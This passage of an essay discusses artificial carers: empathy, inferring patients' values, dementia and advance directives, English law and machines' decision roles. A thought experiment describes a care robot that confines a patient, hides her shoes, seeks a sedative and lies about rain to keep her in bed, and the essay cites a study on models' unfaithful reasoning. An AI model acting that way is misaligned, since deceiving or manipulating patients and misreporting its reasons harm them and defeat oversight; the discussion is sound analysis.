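*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) describes three kinds of empathy that psychologists distinguish. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is concern for the person and readiness to help. According to the article, AI is likely to do well at recognising emotions, but current systems neither share feelings nor care about anyone. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a research review, objects that requiring a machine to share feelings is stricter than the usual definition of empathy in health care, which is understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

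*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) makes the strongest case for felt empathy. They describe clinical empathy as imagining, guided by one's own emotions, what a particular moment feels like to this patient. They accept that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, which leaves open the possibility that a machine could have a working model of a patient's mind. But they deny that a machine can have the kind of empathy that has been shown to help patients.

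One of their reasons bears directly on inferring values. They cite research suggesting that patients don't tell doctors everything at once. A patient might say anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", then wait to see how the doctor reacts. The patient says more only if the doctor seems to notice the worry. Mrs Novak's "I can manage" could be a similar hint. If the carer responds flatly, she may never explain that an assistant once laughed at her in the bath.

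If this is right, empathy helps a carer get evidence, and intelligence can't make up for evidence the patient never gives. But Montemayor and colleagues also hold that the person giving empathy doesn't need any special inner experience. The benefits depend on the patient feeling that someone is following their emotions and is concerned. Montemayor and colleagues still think only an emotional being can attend to a patient in this way. However, if patients talk because they have this feeling, they might tell just as much to a machine that produces it. Researchers therefore need to find out what patients tell machines.

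The evidence on how empathetic chatbots seem is mixed. In 2023, the Lown Institute's *Could AI really replace human doctors?* reported a study in which a chatbot's answers to patients' questions were rated "empathetic" or "very empathetic" nearly ten times as often as doctors' answers. *In praise of empathic AI* points out that the raters were health professionals with no stake in the answers, not the patients who had asked the questions.

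*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations from their own lives and received AI-written replies, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and concern. People seem to want such words to come from someone who means them, which fits Montemayor and colleagues' view.

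But a patient may rate a machine's sympathy lower than a person's and still tell it more. In *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of public views on medical AI, one participant said past trauma made some subjects hard to talk about, which the study treats as a possible difficulty in talking to a machine. Two others thought they might disclose more to a machine because it wouldn't judge them. If Mrs Novak is ashamed of her body, she might explain herself to a machine sooner than to a nurse. Someone who mostly wants company might tell the machine nothing. *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, from the University of Leicester's Care in Uncertainty, calls for research on patients' outcomes, not just on how empathic a reply sounds. Researchers could start by counting what patients disclose to each kind of carer.

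Montemayor and colleagues also argue that a machine without any intention to help could be right about a patient only by accident. This doesn't follow. A finger clip that measures blood oxygen has no intentions, but its readings aren't right by accident, because engineers built and tested it to be accurate.

Their argument about manipulation is stronger. They compare a machine that reads feelings but doesn't share them to a psychopath, who can be very good at recognising others' feelings and exploit them without remorse. A carer that knew Mrs Novak hated being a nuisance could use this to hurry her through her bath. So a machine's understanding of a patient can harm her, depending on what the machine is trying to do.

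### The robot that keeps patients in bed

Poulsen and Burmeister, who designed the Attento, imagine a robot without consciousness that pursues the wrong aim when asked to provide good care. It takes good care to mean preventing harm, and confines its patients to bed so that they can't fall. Poulsen and Burmeister think a conscious robot would see the goals that a human carer takes for granted, such as letting people walk about.

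We can test this diagnosis by imagining that the robot has perfect understanding but keeps the same goal. It knows that Mrs Novak would hate to be confined and would badly miss the garden, and that its designers would be horrified. If its only goal is to reduce the number of falls, none of this gives it a reason to let her up. It might even use what it knows to keep her there, for instance by telling her that it looks like rain. So a badly stated goal is a large part of the fault, and more understanding wouldn't fix it.

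Suppose the designers correct the goal but leave the robot with no grasp of what people want. They tell it to prevent falls without confining anyone, so it hides Mrs Novak's shoes. They forbid that, and it asks the doctor for a sedative. They can keep adding rules, but they can't foresee everything. The robot needs to work out what the designers meant and what Mrs Novak would object to, which takes a working model of other minds. It also needs the goal of acting on what it works out. Neither the model nor the goal obviously requires the robot to feel anything.

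A robot running on a current language model is unlikely to make such a crude mistake, if only because medical texts explain that long periods in bed weaken muscles and cause pressure sores. It would be more likely to make less noticeable mistakes, such as suggesting a little too often that Mrs Novak stay in her chair.

Poulsen and Burmeister think a care robot needs to understand the patient's subjective context, though they don't claim that it needs subjective experience. They think "functional consciousness" would be enough for this understanding, meaning a program that does some of the jobs that consciousness does in people. Their example is LIDA, which is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. According to that theory, many specialised processes run in the mind at once without our being aware of them. They compete for attention, and the winner's information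 becomes available to all the others. LIDA repeats a similar cycle in which it builds a picture of the current situation, selects the most important part, broadcasts it to the rest of the program and chooses an action.

LIDA implements only part of the theory. Poulsen and Burmeister write that this "is enough to provide good care", but they do not test that claim.

The claim is also doubtful in principle, because broadcasting determines which parts of a program receive information, not whether the information is correct. Suppose Mrs Novak goes quiet during her bath and the robot takes this for consent. If that interpretation wins the competition to be broadcast, every part of the robot will receive the same mistake. A robot with a global workspace and the single goal of reducing falls could still keep her in bed. By contrast, a language model asked what a carer should avoid when preventing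 falls can readily list confining people, although nobody designed it around Baars's theory.

Poulsen and Burmeister are right that a carer at the bathroom door has to bring together, within a few seconds, what it can hear, what it remembers about this patient and how she ranks her values. A global workspace might be a good way to build this ability, but it is an engineering choice that designers would have to compare with the alternatives on real cases.

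They also suggest that patients might feel better cared for by a conscious robot, because it would care about them. But they also say that functional consciousness need not involve any experience, so a patient who took comfort from a robot like LIDA for that reason would probably be mistaken.

### New situations

Much everyday care requires only predicting what a patient will want. If Mrs Novak has taken her tea without milk for forty years, the carer doesn't need to know why, though her reasons matter more when her circumstances change.

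Suppose Mr Doyle has refused to go to hospital five times. His cancer then begins to block his bowel, and doctors offer to insert a stent, a small tube to hold it open. This would mean a day in hospital, but without the stent he would probably be admitted in an emergency and might die there. A system that had learned only from his past choices would predict another refusal. Someone who knew that he wants to die at home, and that he dislikes hospitals when they do nothing useful, would expect him to consider the stent seriously.

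Ordinary measures of accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a patient makes 95 familiar decisions and five that are unlike any before. One system goes by past choices and another by the patient's reasons, which it sometimes misjudges:

| System | Familiar decisions right | New decisions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by past choices | 93 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 94% |
| Goes by reasons | 88 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 92% |

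The figures are invented, but a buyer who compared only the totals would choose the system that was nearly always wrong about decisions like the stent. New decisions often have the highest stakes, because serious illness keeps putting people in situations they haven't faced before. A carer could go by habit for tea and by reasons for anything unfamiliar, as long as it could tell familiar decisions from unfamiliar ones.

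### Unusual patients

Reasons also matter for patients whose values differ from those of most people around them. Poulsen and Burmeister cite research showing that dignity means different things to different patients. One man might feel humiliated if a carer sees him undressed, while another doesn't mind that but is furious when staff discuss his treatment in front of him without including him. A carer that knew only that both men valued dignity would draw a curtain for both, which wouldn't address what upsets the second man.

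A machine may misjudge these patients because of the assumptions about people built into it. Graves and Compson (2024) point out in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* that behavioural scientists often generalise from people in rich Western societies, who are unusual by world standards, and that developers may build the same assumptions into AI. A carer designed around individual choice might conclude that a woman who leaves decisions to her eldest son is under pressure, when she thinks families should decide this way. It might also conclude that another woman defers willingly when she is under pressure. The carer can't infer from a woman's culture which is true of her, so it has to find out what she thinks.

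Graves and Compson think the idea of "genuine" care also depends partly on culture. They cite evidence that many non-Western traditions pay less attention to a person's intentions and more to the outcome. They also cite research on older patients in Japan, some of whom prefer care from robots because they don't feel obliged to give a robot anything in return. For those patients, a carer's human feelings are a disadvantage. Mrs Novak might likewise prefer a machine in the bathroom because it isn't another person looking at her.

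Graves and Compson agree with critics that purely robotic care of older people would be dystopian, but they argue that some robotic care is coming anyway and should respond to suffering as well as it can.

### Explaining a decision to the patient

A patient who hears the carer's reasons can correct them. If the carer tells Mrs Novak that it has moved her bath to the afternoon because she likes to be alone, she can reply that she likes to be alone in the mornings, when her hip is stiff and she doesn't want anyone to see her struggle. The carer then learns something it could hardly have discovered from her choices.

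This works only if the carer gives its real reasons. A language model can always produce a plausible explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now out of date, but newer ones need the same test before anyone relies on their explanations.

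An artificial carer could tell Mrs Novak that it recommends a shower chair because she is afraid of falling, when it would recommend one to any woman of 80. She can partly check whether her fear matters by telling the carer that she isn't afraid. If it recommends the chair just as firmly but gives another reason, her fear probably had little effect on the recommendation.

People give bad explanations too, and often don't know why they did something. But a nurse has to answer to Mrs Novak, to colleagues and to an employer for what she decides. *Why care resists coding* (2026) uses this accountability to distinguish between kinds of medical AI. It accepts systems that assist clinicians, as long as people clearly remain responsible for interpreting and communicating the results. It objects mainly to systems that replace some of the personal work with patients, because these systems have no experience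 of their own and nobody can hold them to account as participants in the relationship.

How much this matters depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant with therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where many people think the patient must feel that the carer is truly concerned for them. Reminding Mrs Novak about her tablets is a task for a care assistant. Telling Mr Doyle that chemotherapy won't help him any more is closer to therapy. A machine might correctly infer that he wants to be told plainly, at home, with his daughter beside him, but he may still want to hear it from a doctor who will be sorry to tell him.

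## When values change or the patient cannot confirm them

At 80, Mrs Novak wants to wash alone. At 86, she might have advanced dementia and hum happily while an assistant sponges her back. A carer could know exactly what she used to want and what she enjoys now, and still not know which should guide how she is washed. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1980s, mostly by discussing a case in which a woman's life depends on the answer.

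### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. Carter recounts in *Advance Directives* (2022) that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, a contented woman with dementia, had signed an advance directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the condition. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, her carers have to decide whether to follow the directive and let her die.

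*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out that Firlik's account leaves out the earlier stages of the patient's illness, when she may have been confused and frightened. But antibiotics can affect only the time she has left, which so far looks pleasant.

### Dworkin and the earlier decision

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect a bad decision. He rejects the usual answer, that people know their own interests best, because we also let people knowingly act against their interests, such as by smoking when they wish they didn't or refusing treatment so that someone else can have it. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so he concludes that carers should follow the decision she made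 when she could.

To show that an old decision can outweigh a present wish, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is lucid when he begs, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had a transfusion. Dworkin thinks the doctors should then withhold it because the man, like Margo, is in no state to revoke his earlier decision.

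Dworkin denies that the man's later horror decides the case. He argues that doctors should give blood to a man who begs for it with a clear mind, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. This shows that expected regret can't override a competent change of mind. It doesn't show that the man's earlier decision would still bind the doctors if he were never going to regret the transfusion. Margo's case is of this second kind, because she will never recover and regret her antibiotics.

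Dworkin also argues that the directive serves Margo's interests. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having good experiences such as her pleasure in painting, from critical interests, which are in what a person thinks makes their life better, whether or not they feel the benefit. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a sailor who loved his wooden boat, which people can still look after for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's critical interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading survives in the same way and outweighs her enjoyment.

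On this view, a carer has to find out whether Margo made a decision about her present situation, whether she changed her mind while she still could, and whether she has lost the general ability to live by her convictions. Most of the evidence, such as the directive, her letters and the memories of people who discussed it with her, is old.

Dworkin says that only an actual past decision about the patient's present circumstances has this authority. A guess about what would fit her former habits is merely evidence of her best interests. So if Margo had signed nothing, even a very accurate prediction by a P4 that she would have refused antibiotics would not have the authority of a directive. If a search found a decision she had forgotten to tell her family about, that decision might have it.

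### Dresser and present experience

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser puts Margo's present life first. She argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. A decision made today can end or prolong Margo's present life, but it can't improve her past.

Dresser (2018) writes in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that healthy people tend to overestimate how much illness and disability will reduce their well-being. People with dementia often adapt to their condition, and may forget the values behind their directives.

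If Margo refused treatment in her directive because she expected to be miserable, her happiness now is a good objection to following it, because her carers can see that her forecast was wrong. But she may have thought that such a life would be degrading even if she enjoyed it, in which case her happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake. A carer therefore needs to know why she signed the directive as well as what it says.

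If Dresser is right, the carer has to infer what Margo's days are like for her and how a treatment would feel. *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004) lists pain, distress, pleasure and enjoyment among the things to weigh. Evidence includes whether she eats, sleeps, joins in or pulls at a drip, and an artificial carer that spent all day with her could collect plenty of it. It could also correct her family's judgement of how she is doing, since relatives tend to underestimate older people's quality of life.

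The evidence supports some decisions better than others. Antibiotic tablets would be a small burden on Margo and might give her years of painting. Chemotherapy would be harder to justify, because she might feel sick for weeks without understanding why. When a patient is barely conscious, the carer has little evidence of what they value.

Carers also disagree about what counts as a burden. Some would count only what the patient feels, while others would include indignities that a reasonable person would mind. In *Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that when nobody knew a patient's wishes, families could stop treatment only if the burdens of the patient's life clearly outweighed its benefits and severe, unavoidable pain made treatment inhumane. One judge objected that this made pain the only measure. A machine built to minimise signs of pain would have the same fault, and would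 not detect it if Margo was bored.

### Jaworska and the capacity to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's theory but disputes his claim that patients with Alzheimer's disease can no longer form critical interests. Living by one's convictions requires having them and working out how to act on them, and the disease can destroy the second ability while sparing the first. A woman may still think it important to help others but be too confused to see how. Jaworska thinks the woman's present values should then guide her care, and that other people should help her act on them.

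A carer would have to distinguish what the patient values from what she merely wants. Carter reports that Jaworska uses three signs that a patient values something: she thinks she is right to value it, her sense of her own worth depends on it, and it matters to her apart from how it makes her feel.

Suppose Mrs Novak folds towels every afternoon. If she only likes the feel of warm cotton, any towel will do. If she is trying to be useful, she will probably be upset to see someone tip the folded pile back into the basket for her to start again. An artificial carer could notice the difference and bring her towels that the home needs folding. A carer who knew from old records that she once ran a school kitchen would also understand why she won't eat until everyone has a plate.

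Carter goes further and argues that carers should overrule Margo's directive if the treatment is painless. A defender of Dworkin could compare dementia to a hallucinogenic drug, which might lead someone to express values that aren't really theirs. The cases differ because a person can disown what they said once the drug wears off, whereas Margo's present attitudes may last for the rest of her life.

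A more radical objection to Dworkin is that a person whose memories and personality have gone is no longer the same person. Margo's directive would then be someone else's, and Dworkin concedes that many of his arguments would fail. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds the milder view that she is the same person but has less stake in what her earlier self wanted as the psychological links between them weaken. An artificial carer that followed McMahan would rely less on old records as she changed more, though he thinks her earlier self's serious interests should still prevail in a case like Margo's.

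Dresser and Jaworska have the better case on Mrs Novak's bath, since she made no formal decision about it and is plainly enjoying herself. The carer can still respect her former modesty by choosing a female assistant and keeping a towel over her.

### Experiences that change what people value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a harder problem than faulty forecasts, which is that some experiences, such as having a first child, change what someone values as well as what they know. In her best-known example, people can choose to become vampires, and everyone who has done it is glad. Their gladness doesn't settle whether to join them, because becoming a vampire may have caused it.

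Serious illness can work in the same way. Mr Doyle might dread a feeding tube now but be content with one after six months, because quiet evenings with his daughter have come to matter more to him than meals. Better information could correct a mistake about how the tube feels, but it couldn't settle whether he should decide by the values he has now or those he would have later.

Some patients change their minds during illness, and Murali and colleagues looked for the reasons. In one study, people who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In others, patients who misunderstood their prognosis shifted towards wanting aggressive treatment, and those who felt hopeless shifted towards valuing quality of life over length of life. Age and gender, which a P3 would use, did not predict who would change.

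Group figures can hide these shifts. Among the frail patients Etkind and colleagues followed, individuals' ratings were least stable for the aim of extending life. Yet the share who rated it as important looks fairly steady, at 43% at the start, 32% after 12 weeks and 39% after 24.

### Old records and frequent updates

A model trained on old records inherits this problem. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of patients' yes-or-no choices in March, and 30% of patients reverse their choice by September. If the reversals are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its accuracy in September will be:

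(0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.66

That is slightly worse than the 68% accuracy relatives usually achieve. Even a perfect model of patients' views in March would be right only 70% of the time.

The carer can ask again, but it then has to distinguish a change of values from a bad night. Murali and colleagues cite a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions. Suppose Mr Doyle has long rated his wish to live longer at 8 out of 10, and one night says 2. A model that gives the new answer half the weight lowers its estimate to 5. One that gives it a tenth of the weight lowers its estimate only to 7.4, but if his values have changed and he says 2 every night, the estimate won't fall below 5 until the seventh night.

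Robinson and colleagues note that existing evidence doesn't show how often to review a patient's plans. It would make sense to ask the patient about them after events that tend to change people's minds, such as a hospital admission or bad news, and again once he is calmer. If he has changed his mind because he misunderstood his prognosis, someone should explain it to him before the model learns from his answer.

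Updating the model can't solve Margo's case, because choosing which period's data to train it on means siding with either Dworkin or Dresser. A model trained only on data from before her diagnosis would predict what Dworkin wants to know, while one trained on the past month would be more useful to Dresser.

### Patients whose values have not settled

Unlike Margo, who once had settled values, a child may not have any yet. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) ask in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* whether a model could predict what a young patient will later prefer. They call such a model a P5, and no one has built one.

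Their main example is Hannah, who is 12 and has heart failure caused by treatment for leukaemia. She will probably die within months without a transplant, but she refuses one and says she won't change her mind. They base the case on a real patient, Hannah Jones, who did change her mind and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

A P5 could try to predict either what an adult Hannah would choose if she could travel back in time or whether she will later be glad of the decision that others made. Nearly all the available evidence concerns later gladness, which the decision itself can affect. A teenager who builds her identity around a choice may endorse it whichever way it went, while another may regret either choice because both options were bad. If Hannah would come to endorse whatever happened, correctly predicting this would not help her doctors decide.

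The evidence is also biased because, as with resuscitation, it comes only from survivors. Forcing treatment on Hannah might also have hardened her opposition, and being free to refuse may have helped her reconsider.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a P5 can't support substituted judgment. An adult has a claim to decide for a later self who has lost capacity, but a future Hannah who doesn't exist yet has no authority over the present one. Her predicted views could still help show what is best for her, but someone would have to choose which future Hannah's views to use, since she may think differently at 18, 40 and 80.

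This makes accuracy harder to interpret. A P4 that was right 80% of the time would predict patients' wishes better than most of the relatives who now do so. Parents and doctors don't decide for children by predicting what the children will want as adults, so 80% accuracy wouldn't show that a P5 improved on their judgement.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a P5 could be most useful for young people who lack full capacity now but will gain it. They advise against predicting the autonomous preferences of people who will never gain it, because nobody could check the result. These patients may still care deeply about particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't weigh up treatments but loves painting or dancing. A carer can learn this by watching them, and choose the treatment that lets them keep doing what they love.

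### What the law asks

Knowing what a patient values doesn't give a carer the right to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions for adults who lack capacity, and section 4 sets out how to determine their best interests. The decision-maker must:

- consider whether the person may regain capacity, and when;
- help them take part as far as practicable;
- consider their past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity;
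- consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them;
- consult carers and others interested in their welfare, where practicable and appropriate.

Anyone deciding about life-sustaining treatment must also not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death.

Section 4 gives neither past nor present wishes automatic priority, so it doesn't adopt Dworkin's view or Dresser's. A machine's prediction could be evidence of a patient's values, but it wouldn't bind anyone. A valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors under separate sections of the Act. It stops binding them if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it, so what Margo says and does could matter legally as well as morally.

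The Supreme Court explained the best-interests test in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James was gravely ill in intensive care but still took pleasure in his family's visits. His hospital wanted permission to withhold certain treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. He died before the Supreme Court ruled. Lady Hale held that the test should "consider matters from the patient's point of view", and rejected judging his wishes by what a reasonable patient would want. She added that a patient's wishes don't always prevail, and that illness may have changed a patient's earlier views.

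The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities went further in a 2014 comment. It called for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" to replace best interests when significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants. A carer would then interpret what Margo wants, and couldn't override it just because something else would be better for her. But the psychiatrist George Szmukler points out that a person's will, meaning their deeper commitments, can conflict with their present preferences. Margo's may, and the committee's phrase leaves unclear which a carer should follow.

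The Mental Health Act 2025 gives recorded wishes a larger role in psychiatric care in England and Wales, partly through advance choice documents, in which people set out the treatment they would want if they became unwell. The Act covers treatment for mental disorder, so it wouldn't apply to the decision about whether to give Margo antibiotics.

### Helping patients choose

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) argues that developers should put at least as much effort into helping patients decide in advance as into predicting what they would have decided. A patient's own statement is better evidence than an inference. It is also an exercise of self-determination through which the patient authorises others to act, and even a correct prediction can't give that authorisation.

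They describe digital tools that could help. Some simulate future states of health, point out contradictions in a directive or put medical information into simpler language. Others store directives where doctors can find them, or prompt staff to start a conversation. A P4 that drafted a directive for the patient to correct would be another.

This is a strong argument for patients like Mr Doyle, who can still speak for himself, but it is incomplete because a recorded choice can go out of date just as a prediction can. Dworkin holds that Margo's directive keeps its authority anyway, while Dresser holds that a free choice made years ago doesn't settle how to treat her now.

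Some patients can't be helped to choose. A young woman may lose consciousness without ever having thought about life support, and some people never gain the capacity to decide about it. Others won't discuss death, even with good software. Funer and Hempeler accept this and see a role for predictors in such cases. Helping people choose would make these cases rarer, and it can continue after a patient loses the capacity for large decisions. Mrs Novak, for example, may not understand a directive but can still point to the blue towel.

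### Evidence, advocacy and decisions

Proposals differ over how much authority a machine should have, and the ACPAgent paper alone suggests several possible roles. In the most modest, the machine would show Margo's family and doctors her directive, what she said about it and how she spends her days, and leave them to weigh this evidence. Rid and Wendler's idea of using a P3 as a discussion aid is similar.

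An advocate would argue for what the patient wants when others overlook it. It might remind busy ward staff that Mr Doyle asked to go home, or that Mrs Novak cries whenever a particular assistant washes her. Margo would need an advocate that could argue for both her directive and her present happiness, because arguing for only one would mean deciding in advance whether her earlier or her present values counted.

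A machine could also make the decision, subject to a person's approval. Rid and Wendler describe two versions, which Funer and Hempeler summarise. Under a weak default, carers follow the machine's prediction unless a surrogate objects. Under a strong default, they follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Under another proposal, an algorithm would take priority over relatives when nobody has the legal right to decide.

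A default gives the least protection to patients who have nobody to object. Human approval helps only if the person giving it has time, can see the underlying evidence and is willing to disagree. Recording their own view before seeing the machine's would be one safeguard. It also matters who gives the approval, because Refolo and colleagues report a concern that predictors could strengthen clinicians' authority at the expense of families. Usually nobody can check a prediction once the patient has lost capacity, so a predictor's safest role in life-and-death decisions is to supply evidence.

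Everyday care needs a different arrangement, because no one will approve each of Mrs Novak's baths. Her family and nurses could agree in advance what the carer must refer to them and what it may adjust by itself, such as the time, the music and the choice of assistant. Within those limits, it could respond to her current reactions, stop whenever she resists, and call someone if she stops humming.
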